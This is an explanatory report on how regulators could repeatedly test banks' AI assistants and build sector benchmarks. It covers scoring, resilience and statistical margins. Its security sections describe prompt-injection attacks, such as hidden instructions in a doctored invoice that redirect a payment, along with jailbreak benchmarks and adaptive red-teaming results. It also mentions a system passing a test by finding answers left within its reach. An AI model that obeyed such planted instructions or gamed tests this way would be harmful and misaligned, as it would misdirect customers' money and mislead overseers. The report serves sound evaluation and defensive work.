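# Regular Testing of AI Systems by Regulators, and the Benchmarks It Could Create

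## What it means for a regulator to test AI systems regularly

In regulator-led testing of artificial intelligence (AI), a public authority decides what to test, how and when, even if a contractor does the work. Under one proposal, an authority would test the AI systems of many firms in a sector at set intervals, using the same method each time, and pool the results. The scores would form a benchmark against which any firm could judge its own system. Much of the recent discussion comes from British finance. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that 86% of firms there now use AI, according to a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator that oversees how financial firms treat their customers.

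A bank might offer its customers an AI assistant that answers questions about accounts and fees and can start a payment on request.

### The model and the system

The assistant's AI model is its trained component, usually a large language model (a program that produces text based on patterns in huge amounts of writing), which the bank probably rents from an outside supplier. The AI system is what the customer deals with, and it includes the model, the bank's data and payment tools, the limits the bank has placed on them, and the staff who oversee it all. *AI Live Testing* (Towers, 2026) makes much the same distinction. Ed Towers, who heads the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, looks at systems because he thinks the risks and benefits of an AI use make sense only in the context of that use.

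Two banks could rent the same model and end up with very different assistants. One bank might let the assistant pay only people the customer has paid before and pass any other payment request to staff. The other might let it pay anyone. A trick that empties an account at the second bank does little harm at the first, even if the model responds identically in both.

According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* (2026), firms that use advanced AI models for cyber defence say the value they get depends less on the model than on the "harness", meaning the tools, workflows, data and controls around it. This is consistent with Towers's argument, but it is the firms' impression rather than the result of a controlled comparison.

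### Functioning, resilience and security

Functioning is how well an AI system does its intended task under normal conditions. The bank's assistant functions well if it quotes the right overdraft fee, sends the right sum to the right person and passes a complaint to staff when the bank's rules require it. One correct answer proves little, because AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that almost every respondent to the consultation made this point.

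Resilience is how well a system keeps working, or recovers, when inputs, data, suppliers or surroundings change or fail. For example, the supplier might update the model overnight, or the payment network might go down halfway through a transfer. A resilient assistant may well stop making payments during the outage, but it should tell the customer, hand over to staff and not send the money twice when the network comes back. Problems can also develop more slowly. Respondents to the FCA described "data drift", in which the data a model receives in use move away from its training data and its performance grows erratic.

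Security is how well a system withstands people who try to misuse, mislead or break it. A fraudster might pose as the account holder, or coax the assistant into revealing another customer's details. The fraudster might also hide instructions in an invoice, so that when the customer asks the assistant to pay it, the money goes to the wrong account.

The invoice example shows why resilience and security need separate tests. A badly scanned invoice and a doctored one can lead to the same wrong payment. But bad scans turn up at some ordinary rate, while a fraudster tries one wording after another until something works and then uses it on every customer. An assistant that handles nearly all damaged invoices correctly may still make a wrong payment because of one doctored invoice that the bank did not foresee.

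Other bodies categorize these qualities differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used framework for managing AI risk. An excerpt, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. The framework also distinguishes robustness, the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, from resilience, the ability to withstand unexpected events or changes in use. Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework* gives both definitions. For a bank's assistant the two overlap, and "resilience" can cover both. NIST is revising the framework, so its terms may change again.

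### Test, benchmark, pass mark, standard

A test is a single measurement. For example, a supervisor asks a bank's AI assistant a set of questions about fees and counts the correct answers. The count is hard to interpret by itself, because nobody knows whether the questions were easy or how other banks' assistants would have done.

A benchmark is a fixed method of testing and scoring, with reference results that people can compare a system against. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025), from the European Commission's in-house research service, likewise describes benchmarks as a way of comparing systems to a standard or reference point.

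Testing alone does not set a pass mark, the score that separates an acceptable result from an unacceptable one. Respondents to the FCA asked whether 90% accuracy in predicting an outcome is enough or a firm should require 95%, and how the threshold should vary by use. They also asked whether a model need only match the human process it replaces or must do much better. Someone has to settle these questions by weighing the harm that errors cause. The industry average does not settle them, because average performance is still poor if every bank's assistant accepts doctored invoices.

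A regulatory standard is a requirement that a system or firm must meet, or one that a firm can meet to be presumed to be acting lawfully. Legislators can write the requirement before anyone can measure it, as they did in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from AI in listed sensitive uses.

### Three things that people call AI testing

Regularly testing an AI system such as the bank's assistant means testing it as the firm uses it, with the firm's data, tools and staff in place. The FCA already does this on a small scale through its AI Live Testing scheme. Firms with a nearly finished product apply to join, then go through a discovery phase, a check of their own testing framework, and tests of the system itself, with help from the FCA and a technical contractor, Advai.

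Testing whether a firm's networks would withstand attackers who use AI is a different exercise, since the firm need not use any AI itself. Concern about such attacks grew sharply during 2026. The FCA and the Bank of England both published material on advanced AI and cyber resilience on 2 September, and in October European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times.

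Another kind of testing checks whether a model has dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, examines whether the most advanced models could help someone carry out a chemical, biological or cyber attack, whether they can act on their own in ways that limit human oversight, and how well their safeguards hold. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes this work after its first year. A high score on such a test can be a cause for concern, for example if it shows that a model is expert at breaking into computers. The result also has almost no bearing on whether a bank's assistant quotes the right fee.

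Regulators could still use methods and institutions from these neighbouring fields. For example, the institute periodically runs its test suites on publicly available systems to create baselines for judging new ones, and a sector benchmark would need something similar.

The phrase "AI stress test" is also confusing. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for such tests in January 2026, but it meant exercises to help firms prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems, according to The Star's *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). These exercises would not require anyone to score an AI system.

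### The proposal, step by step

Applied to assistants like the bank's, the proposal runs as follows.

1. The authority settles a common method, with the same tasks, conditions and scoring for every system of one type, such as customer assistants that can start payments.
2. The authority or its contractor applies the method to many firms' systems in one test round, a scheduled occasion on which all of them face the same tests.
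3. It pools the results, perhaps without the firms' names.
4. From the pool it works out a reference level, for instance the range of scores that comparable systems reached.
5. It repeats the round at a set interval.
6. Possibly, a regulator or legislature turns the reference level, or a stricter mark, into a requirement.

A regulator can stop well before the final step, which is the only one that creates a legal duty. Pooled results show it how the sector is performing, and a reference level gives firms something to compare themselves with. People who favour official assessment disagree about how far to go. In *The Mills Review*, commissioned by the FCA's board, Mills (2026) recommended that the FCA consider building its own capability to assess AI models and systems, so as not to depend solely on what firms and suppliers say about themselves, but added that this should not turn into "a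 certification function". *Towards an AI Accountability Policy* (2023) proposed going further, nearly as far as a legal duty. It called for standardised benchmarks and audits for each high-risk use, with the results in a public registry, and suggested that they could serve as the conformity assessment (the official check that a product meets legal requirements) under the EU's AI Act.

Regulators need to repeat tests because AI systems change after they are tested. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, warned in October 2026 that the actions and abilities of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) can shift over time, especially when firms give them new tools or prompts, as PYMNTS reported in *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance,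 concludes that passing a benchmark once does not permanently qualify a high-risk system for deployment. It recommends testing again after model updates, new data, changed prompts or a shift in the user population. These changes can happen at any time, so a regulator that tests annually would probably also need to test after major changes.

The common method may be the hardest part. In early 2026 NIST asked for comments on draft practices for benchmark tests of language models, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued a best-practice document that leaves out attack testing, most testing of agents and the interpretation of results. A regulator would need all three to test an assistant that can move money.

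### Why people want it, and why others doubt it

Firms now test privately and by different methods. Harriet Rees, chief information officer at Starling Bank and the government's AI "champion" for financial services, told the Financial Times in early 2026 that banks rely on internal checks with no shared benchmark, according to FStech's *UK weighs standardised testing regime for bank AI models*. If one bank tests its assistant on easy questions and another uses hard ones, a supervisor can't tell from their scores which assistant is more accurate. Rees asked the government to consider central, independent testing of the AI models that banks use, many of which are American. This would cover only part of what a customer interacts with.

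Supporters hope that agreed procedures would give regulators a way to check compliance with security standards and firms a way to demonstrate it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that both now lack this. Supporters also hope that banks could stop repeating one another's checks on the same underlying models, which The Global Treasurer's *Why the UK is Mulling a Centralised Testing Regime for Banking AI* (2026) lists among the motives for centralised testing. Authorities might also catch a fault in a widely shared model when each firm alone would see only faint signs of it, a danger that Mills describes. An article in Lawfare argues for a standing benchmarking body, modelled on the insurers' institute that crash-tests cars in the United States, to keep regulators as well informed as AI developers.

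Sceptics of regular testing can point to several problems. The Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 studies and reports that many benchmarks fail to measure what they are supposed to measure and that developers chase scores for their own sake. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a study of robustness under the EU AI Act, notes that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. In *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services*, Goel (2026) reports that participants at an April 2026 workshop of banks, regulators and academics saw rare, severe failures as a basic blind spot of benchmarks. The Royal Statistical Society warned the FCA that firms may mistake official testing for approval, despite any disclaimers. The AI Security Institute judged the science too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

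The most awkward doubt is whether a common test makes sense at all. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a framework, which NIST put out for comment in August 2026, that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. Scores are comparable only if every assistant faces the same tasks, but an assistant that can pay only familiar recipients faces different risks from one that can pay anybody. Panellists at the workshop thought benchmarks were useful for checking minimum functionality but weak at revealing worst-case outcomes. If they are right, a shared test could set a minimum standard for the sector, but each bank would still have to test its own assistant for its own risks.

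### Whether any authority does this yet

No UK authority runs a regular test of AI systems across a sector. UK law does not require firms in regulated industries to have AI models assessed before they deploy them, FStech reports. The closest thing to a regular test is the FCA's AI Live Testing, which is small and voluntary. The FCA lists seven firms in the first group, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and offers them tailored support but no league table or common score. The second group is testing until the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027, according to QA Financial's *Barclays, UBS and Lloyds join FCA's live AI testing push in UK* (2026). In November the FCA opened a platform that pools information from across the sector, but FCA (2026) describes its contents as real-world examples of AI adoption, not test results.

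Rees considered the AI Security Institute the obvious body to do this work, but a government spokesperson said ministers were not exploring extending its remit to testing third-party models. The FCA may move sooner. It says it is building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work, including the assessment capability. It has chosen to handle the seventh, a public financial-guidance tool, differently.

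Khaleej Times reports that US bank supervisors have been asking banks what limits they place on AI agents and how they would shut one down. The supervisors are questioning management rather than testing the agents. NIST does run official tests, using a common method and data that developers have not seen, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme for testing models, beginning with those that process both images and text, rather than the systems that firms build from them. Rees says that the AI Security Institute agreed with her that there was "nothing else out there like this today", but the view of two British parties is weak evidence about the EU, China, Singapore or South Korea.

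## How one round of testing measures functioning, resilience and security

NIST's draft practices divide a test into three stages: choosing the objective and the tests, running them, then analysing and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) gives more detail on the first two. A regulator testing the bank's assistant could follow the same order and add the attack tests that NAAIMES leaves out.

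### Settling the scope, the version and the tasks

The regulator first has to define what it is measuring. "The quality of customer assistants" is too vague to test, but a tester can measure "the share of routine requests that the assistant completes correctly, for personal customers writing in English". That definition also clearly excludes business customers and people writing in Welsh. NAAIMES advises evaluators to settle the definition before they run any tests, because it limits what anyone can claim from the score.

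The regulator would next record the model's version and host, the bank's standing instructions to it, its tools and payment limits, and the date of its fee table. The model's name alone does not identify the system, or even the model, because hosting companies can run the same model in a compressed form or let it take in less text at once. NAAIMES warns that such copies may differ materially in what they can do. If the supplier updates the model halfway through the round, the scores before and after the update belong to different systems.

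The testers can draw most tasks from real customer requests, with the names changed, in roughly the proportions they arrive. They would add more of the rare cases that can do serious harm, such as a payment from a dead customer's account. Someone has to check the correct answer to every task, or the regulator would mark banks down for its own mistakes. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted to use 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks from a well-known benchmark, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was much higher on the 26 sound tasks.

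*Adapt test strategies and practices for AI systems*, part of the Australian government's AI standard, requires agencies to give testers some independence from developers and to keep the formal test data separate from the data used in development. NAAIMES similarly says that testers who adjust their method on some tasks should report results only from other tasks.

Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do will reword their instructions until it performs at its best. But a regulator wants to know how well a bank's AI system works for the bank's customers, so the regulator should keep each bank's settings and standardize only the tasks and scoring.

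### Running and scoring

Testers first do a small trial run to catch faults in the test software. In the full run, the assistant attempts each task several times because language models can vary their answers even when testers switch off the deliberate randomness. This happens partly because the host's computers handle requests in changing batches. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, gave each agent five attempts at every task.

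After a payment task, a program can check whether the ledger shows £40 going to the right person exactly once. The assistant's explanation of a fee is harder to mark, so testers commonly give that job to a second language model with a written marking scheme. NAAIMES recommends comparing the second model's marks with human marks on a representative sample, because its marking errors carry over into every bank's score.

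The testers then combine the results of the repeated attempts. They can count a task as done if any one of five attempts succeeds, which shows whether the assistant can do it at all, or only if all five succeed, which shows whether a customer can rely on it. The stricter count suits payments, and the looser one suits attacks because a fraudster needs only one success.

Testers should publish the margin of error and the version tested along with the score. They should also keep the full logs and read a sample of them, especially the failures. A system can score well through a shortcut, such as finding the answers in files the testers left within its reach, and the average score will not show this.

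### Functioning

Suppose the assistant completes 940 of 1,000 ordinary tasks (94%) on its first attempt. The invented figures below break this result down by type of request.

| Type of request | Tasks | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about accounts and fees | 600 | 582 | 97% |
| Payments | 300 | 279 | 93% |
| Complaints that should go to staff | 100 | 79 | 79% |
| All requests | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

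The average is high mostly because fee questions are common and easy. The assistant mishandles about a fifth of complaints, and the same assistant would have a lower average at a bank with fewer fee questions. The regulator therefore has to publish the mix of tasks along with the average.

Some errors are also more serious than others. If 18 of the 21 failed payments did not go through, the customers were annoyed and tried again. If the other three went to the wrong person, that is 1% of all payments, or about 100 a day at a bank whose assistant makes 10,000 a day. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong amounts in charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in their customer-service tasks, across all the models. They keep severe errors out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but severe failures.

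Differences between groups of customers need the same treatment. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a framework by testers across the UK government, suggests reporting error rates for each group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 tasks came from customers writing in a second language. If the assistant completed 85 of those tasks and 855 of the other 900, its completion rate would be 85% for second-language customers and 95% for everyone else.

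With only 100 tasks in the smaller group, however, chance alone could move its score by about seven points either way, compared with about 1.5 points for the overall 94%. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many tasks, so a regulator that cares about small groups has to over-sample them from the start. Even then, the margin applies only to requests like those in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a system's score on the test's own questions from its likely score on all similar questions. A supervisor wants the second score, which is less certain.

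Repeating each task shows whether an assistant's failures are predictable, which its average success rate does not. Suppose two assistants each complete 94% of 1,000 tasks, but one always fails the same 60 while the other fails every task 6% of the time, at random. The bank can send the first assistant's 60 problem tasks to staff. It can't do that with the second, because nobody knows which customers its failures will affect, and only about 73% of its tasks (0.94⁵) will be completed correctly five times in a row.

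Rabanser and colleagues turn this into a consistency score. For each task, they calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and then average the results across all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Over many attempts, the first assistant would score 1 and the second about 0.77. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and consistency stayed low even where accuracy was high. Overall reliability rose only a little over that period, though it improved more on customer-service tasks than on open-ended research tasks. Because the study used only 26 customer-service tasks, it is better evidence for the measure than for a ranking of the models.

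### Resilience

To measure resilience, the testers repeat the same tasks under worse conditions. They might misspell words, rephrase requests, blur the scanned invoices or remove fields from the customer's record. Suppose the assistant now completes 880 of the 1,000 tasks, or 88%.

The score fell by six percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues would divide the second score by the first, which gives 0.94. Failures have doubled from 60 to 120, and so has the work for the staff who correct them, although both figures make the change look small. The ratio is also useful only alongside the starting score, because an assistant that fell from 50% to 47% would get 0.94 too.

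The net loss also doesn't show how many results changed. For example, 80 tasks that used to succeed might now fail, and 20 that used to fail might now succeed. Some of these changes would happen even if the testers repeated the tasks with no disturbance, which is another reason to run each version several times.

It also helps to apply one disturbance at a time and raise its strength in steps. A single score for "disturbed inputs" depends on how the testers mixed the disturbances, and it does not show a bank what to fix. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested generally coped well with injected software faults and changed data formats, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. The researchers caution that their disturbances cover only part of what agents meet in practice.

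Drift is harder to test in one round because it happens over months. The testers can approximate a test of it by scoring the assistant on requests from two years ago and from last month. Between rounds, the bank can monitor how much current requests differ from the system's training or tuning data. Boban suggests measuring this difference statistically and sending an alert when it passes a threshold. An alert shows only that the requests have changed, so the bank still has to test whether the answers have got worse.

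For a supplier outage, the test should measure how quickly the bank notices, what happens to payments in progress and how long normal service takes to return. A task-success score would penalise the assistant for behaving correctly, because it should complete almost no tasks while the model is unavailable.

Suppose the testers use a copy of the system with dummy accounts and cut the link to the model while 50 payments are under way. The assistant stops accepting new payments after two minutes, and customers can reach staff after six. The testers restore the link after 40 minutes, and the assistant is working again five minutes later. The ledger shows 49 payments made once and one made twice. The testers would report the times to a safe stop, a fallback and recovery, along with the duplicate payment. The duplicate may well be the most important result, since it means the system repeats some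 instructions without checking whether they have already gone through.

The bank's staff are part of this test. If they have not handled a payment by hand for a year, the fallback may not work in practice. Boban warns that automation can weaken the skills people need when they have to take over.

### Security under a fixed set of attacks

The simplest security test uses the same attacks on every bank's assistant. If testers try 400 attacks and 12 achieve the attacker's aim, such as moving money or extracting another customer's details, the attack success rate is 3%. Allowing for chance, the true rate for attacks of this kind is probably between about 1.7% and 5.2%.

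MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces computing benchmarks, has built the largest example of this approach described here. Its v0.5 benchmark, a draft released in October 2025, tests models against jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get round a model's safety rules. For *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) sent 1,200 prompts covering twelve kinds of hazard to each of 39 text models and recorded the share of answers that a language model rated as safe. They then disguised the same prompts using known attack techniques and measured the share again. They call the difference the "Resilience Gap", although in this report's terms it measures security.

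In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the average share of safe responses across 39 models fell from 79.89% under normal conditions to 60.07% under attack. Thirty-five of the models received a lower grade under attack, and none was graded above "Good".

The gap between the safety scores with and without an attack is useful because the prompts and the judge stay the same, so it separates the attack's effect from unsafe behavior the model already showed. But a model that is unsafe even without an attack can have a small gap and so look resilient. Of the twelve hazards, sexual content had the smallest gap, about six points, but also the lowest safe share under attack, 52.87%, because the models already did badly on it without an attack. A regulator would have to publish both scores as well as the difference.

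The judge is a bigger problem. When tested on answers to attack prompts that the researchers had already labelled as safe or unsafe, it passed 17.1% of the unsafe answers and failed 29.7% of the safe ones. With that many safe answers failed, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would score only about 70%. The models averaged nearly 80% under normal conditions, so the judge probably makes fewer mistakes on ordinary prompts than on disguised ones. Part of the gap may therefore come from the judge rather than the models. Goel and colleagues say the judge is not accurate enough for a finished benchmark. They planned a full version for early 2026, but in June MLCommons still listed v0.5 as a draft.

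A model's score also depends on which attacks the benchmark includes, because it weights every technique equally. A few techniques caused most of the damage, and at least one caused almost none. Adding weak attacks would raise every model's score without making any model safer.

### What a 3% success rate means over many tries

If each try has an independent 3% chance of success, all 25 tries fail with probability 0.97²⁵, or about 47%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 53%. But the test results put the true rate anywhere between 1.7% and 5.2%, so that chance could be anywhere from 35% to 74%.

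The calculation fits a fraudster who makes 25 new attempts, as varied as the 400 in the test. It overstates the danger if the fraudster keeps repeating one attempt. In the extreme case, where 12 of the 400 attacks always work and the other 388 never do, someone who picks one at random and repeats it 25 times has only a 3% chance of success. It also overstates the danger if the bank locks the account after three suspicious messages, before the fraudster can make all 25 attempts. It understates the danger if the fraudster learns from each failure or buys an attack that has already worked elsewhere.

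Assuming that repeated attacks succeed independently of one another can overstate their success rate. VentureBeat reports that the security company Gray Swan ran adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, while it did coding work. The success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. Some situations evidently stayed hard to attack even after many attempts.

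The same thing happened in an experiment by the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, covers attacks like the doctored invoice. The team used AgentDojo, a public test environment that simulates an office, travel booking, team chat and banking. In each test, the agent had a legitimate task and encountered hidden instructions to do something harmful.

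For five harmful goals, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average on the first attempt. When the team tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so at least one goal must have been much harder to achieve than the average suggests. The goals also differed in seriousness, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends reporting the success rate for each goal separately, because a low rate on the worst one may matter more than a high rate on the mildest.

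Suppose the bank fixes the weaknesses and none of 400 new attacks succeeds. The true success rate, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance of 400 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰, which drops below 5% only when *p* exceeds roughly 0.75%. In general, no success in *n* independent tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*. At a rate of 0.75%, a fraudster with 25 new tries would have about a 17% chance of at least one success. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 tries without a success. If they repeat the original 400 attacks after the bank has blocked them, a clean result mostly confirms that the blocks work against those attacks.

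### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks lets the regulator test every assistant in the same way and compare one round with the next. But real attackers look for whatever the test left out. In CAISI's experiment, the strongest existing attack on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models, worked 11% of the time. CAISI staff and testers from the UK's AI Security Institute then used some of the simulated office tasks to design new attacks for this model, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time.

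The new attacks also succeeded in the travel, chat and banking simulations, which the team had not designed them for. The model was the same throughout, so the entire rise from 11% to 81% came from the attackers' effort. Developers have long since replaced this model, so its rates are little guide to how current assistants would perform. The experiment is still a strong reason to distrust a low score based only on old attacks.

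*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured adaptive attacks on agents at a much larger scale. It analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, in scenarios that included finance and shopping. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. The organisers hid the models' names so that reputation would not influence the attackers. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

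Those low percentages are easy to misread. The model with the 0.5% rate still failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, so repeated attempts succeeded in more than a third of them. The rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Dziemian and colleagues divided the 8,648 successes by all attempts, including idle experiments, which gives about 3.2%. Dividing by only the 67,634 attempts that participants formally submitted for judging gives about 12.8%. Neither rate is wrong, since participants submitted the attempts that looked promising. But two regulators could publish very different rates from the same evidence unless they agree on what counts as an attempt.

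In one respect the competition was harsher than real life, because the attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. But a fraudster talking to the bank's assistant gets many turns. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single messages with longer conversations on 15 models and found that attack success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of them. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% to 24.68% in the longer conversations, while some other models became more resistant. A test that used only single messages could therefore rank two banks in the wrong order.

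Adaptive tests can be unfair. If skilled attackers spend a week on one bank's assistant and a tired team spends an afternoon on another, the scores reflect the differences between the teams. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI still favours adaptive contests because models increasingly resist the known attacks in fixed tests. A regulator could make adaptive tests fairer by having experts spend the same number of hours attacking each assistant and measuring how much effort each successful attack took.

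Some testers already report effort in this way. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) reported how long experts needed to break a model's safeguards, which for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a 2026 project by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two of the four models it covers could be jailbroken for under $300 each, and for the other two the testers found no general method below about $14,000. A cost is easier to act on than a percentage, because a bank can compare it with what a fraudster stands to gain. A payment limit of £200 changes that comparison even if the model stays the same. However, the estimate goes out of date as soon as somebody publishes a cheaper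 method.

The two approaches work best together. The regulator could run the fixed set on every bank's assistant, then give a team of attackers the same budget for each assistant, and publish the two sets of results separately.

### Why testing the model alone is not enough

Testing only the few models that banks rent would be much cheaper than testing every bank's assistant. But many of the faults that hurt customers arise outside the model, in the data flows, the connections to other software and the screens that people use.

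A test of the model alone would miss failures in the rest of the system. A model may answer every fee question correctly from the document in front of it, but if the bank forgot to update that document in April, customers get last year's fees. The model may order a payment correctly, but the payment software may time out and send the order again. Or the model may recognise a complaint and pass it to a queue that nobody reads at weekends. Small failure rates also add up. If the model, the account lookup and the payment tool each work 98% of the time and fail independently, the customer gets the right result about 94% of the time.

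A model may also look more dangerous in a test than it is in real use, for example behind a bank's payment limits. Dziemian and colleagues tested agents in simulated settings and say that the rates they found do not measure the security of real deployments. They recommend defences outside the model, such as limits on what an agent may do after it has read untrusted material. VentureBeat's figures suggest how much the setting matters. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 63% of cases after 100 attempts when it was doing coding work, but none succeeded even after 200 attempts when it was operating a computer through its screen. It also had extra time to reason in the second setting.

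Customers and staff are also part of the system. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's ARIA programme combines tests of the model and attacks on it with field trials involving people, because some effects appear only in use. A customer may trust a confident wrong answer that an expert tester would have questioned. The Australian standard also requires agencies to test human control directly (in *Test for specified behaviour*) and to check that the system logs errors and changes. For the bank, testing human control means checking that a payment stops when an employee presses "stop".

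To test a whole system, the regulator needs access to each bank's software, usually a copy with dummy accounts so that no real money moves. The copy may differ from the live system in its data, its traffic or the people on duty. It would make sense for the regulator to test each widely used model once, share the results with the banks that rent it, and spend most of its effort on the parts that each bank adds.

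## How repeated test rounds become a shared benchmark

After one round, the regulator has a score for each bank's assistant. A bank that scored 84% doesn't know whether its assistant is worse than one that scored 87% or whether luck explains the gap. If it scores 84% again next year, it doesn't know whether its assistant has failed to improve or the tasks have become harder. The regulator must be able to answer both questions before the scores can work as a benchmark.

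### What the scores need

Besides using a common method, the regulator has to define the group of firms it is comparing. Suppose 30 large banks average 90% in the first round, and ten small lenders join for the second and average 82%. If the large banks' scores stay the same, the sector average still falls to 88%. The regulator could report large banks and small lenders separately, or add an average for the firms that took part in both rounds.

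The regulator should publish the spread of scores as well as the average, because an average alone is of little use to a bank. If the middle half of banks scored between 87% and 93% and the lowest scored 71%, a bank that scored 84% knows that it is in the bottom quarter but far from the worst. The regulator can also use the scores to decide which bank to visit first.

The benchmark also needs at least one reference system, which the regulator never alters and tests in every round alongside the banks' assistants. The regulator could build a plain assistant for this purpose on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

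MLCommons already grades models against a reference. One example is *Llama 3.1 405B Instruct*, which reports a Meta model's results on the French version of the MLCommons safety benchmark. For each hazard, the scale runs from 100% at the "Poor" end to 0% at the "Excellent" end. The boundaries between grades are at about half, one and a half, and three times a single figure, presumably the reference's share of unsafe answers. That figure is about 30% for weapons of mass destruction and about 10% for hate. A good grade is therefore easier to get where the reference is weak. A model that gave unsafe answers to 40% of the weapons prompts would be "Good", while a model that did so for 20% of the hate prompts would be only "Fair".

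### How uncertain a score is

A score is an estimate, because the testers could have picked other tasks. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share of tasks completed and *n* is the number of tasks. For an assistant that completes 90% of 500 tasks, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or about 1.3 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is roughly twice that, so the score is uncertain by about 2.6 points either way.

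The formula assumes that the tasks are unrelated. If testers write ten questions about each of 50 invoices, an assistant that misreads one invoice will probably get several questions wrong, so the 500 questions carry less information than 500 questions about separate invoices would. A common correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of questions per invoice and *ρ* measures how alike the results for one invoice are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten questions per invoice and a *ρ* of 0.3, the margin grows from 2.6 points to about 5.1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applied a correction of this kind to the results of Anthropic models on two popular tests, and some standard errors more than tripled.

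The formula is also unreliable for small samples. If an assistant handles 50 out of 50 complaints correctly, the standard error comes out as zero, as if the assistant could never fail. By the 3/*n* rule, its true failure rate could be as high as 6%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against relying on the usual method with fewer than a few hundred items. A regulator will often have fewer than that for rare requests or small groups of customers, and in those cases should use methods designed for small samples.

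When a regulator compares two banks' AI assistants, both scores are uncertain. Suppose one assistant completes 450 of 500 tasks (90%) and another completes 435 (87%). If each had faced its own random set of tasks, the margin of error on the three-point gap would be about four points, and the regulator could not say which was better. But both faced the same tasks, so the testers can compare them using only the tasks where their results differ. If the better assistant alone succeeded on 25 tasks and the other alone succeeded on ten, the margin shrinks to about 2.3 points, just small enough to separate them. Using identical tasks therefore makes the comparison more precise as well as fairer. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to many models at once and to questions that come in related groups.

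Few testers publish such margins. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a free program for calculating margins, researchers have mostly treated a test score as an exact measurement. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS response to Financial Conduct Authority proposal for AI live testing* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that people often misunderstand the margins they do see. A regulator could help by placing banks in bands and saying when it cannot tell two banks apart.

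### Comparing one round with the next

The regulator can't use the same 500 tasks forever. Fees change, fraudsters find new tricks, and tasks leak to developers. But new tasks may be harder than the old ones, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse assistant.

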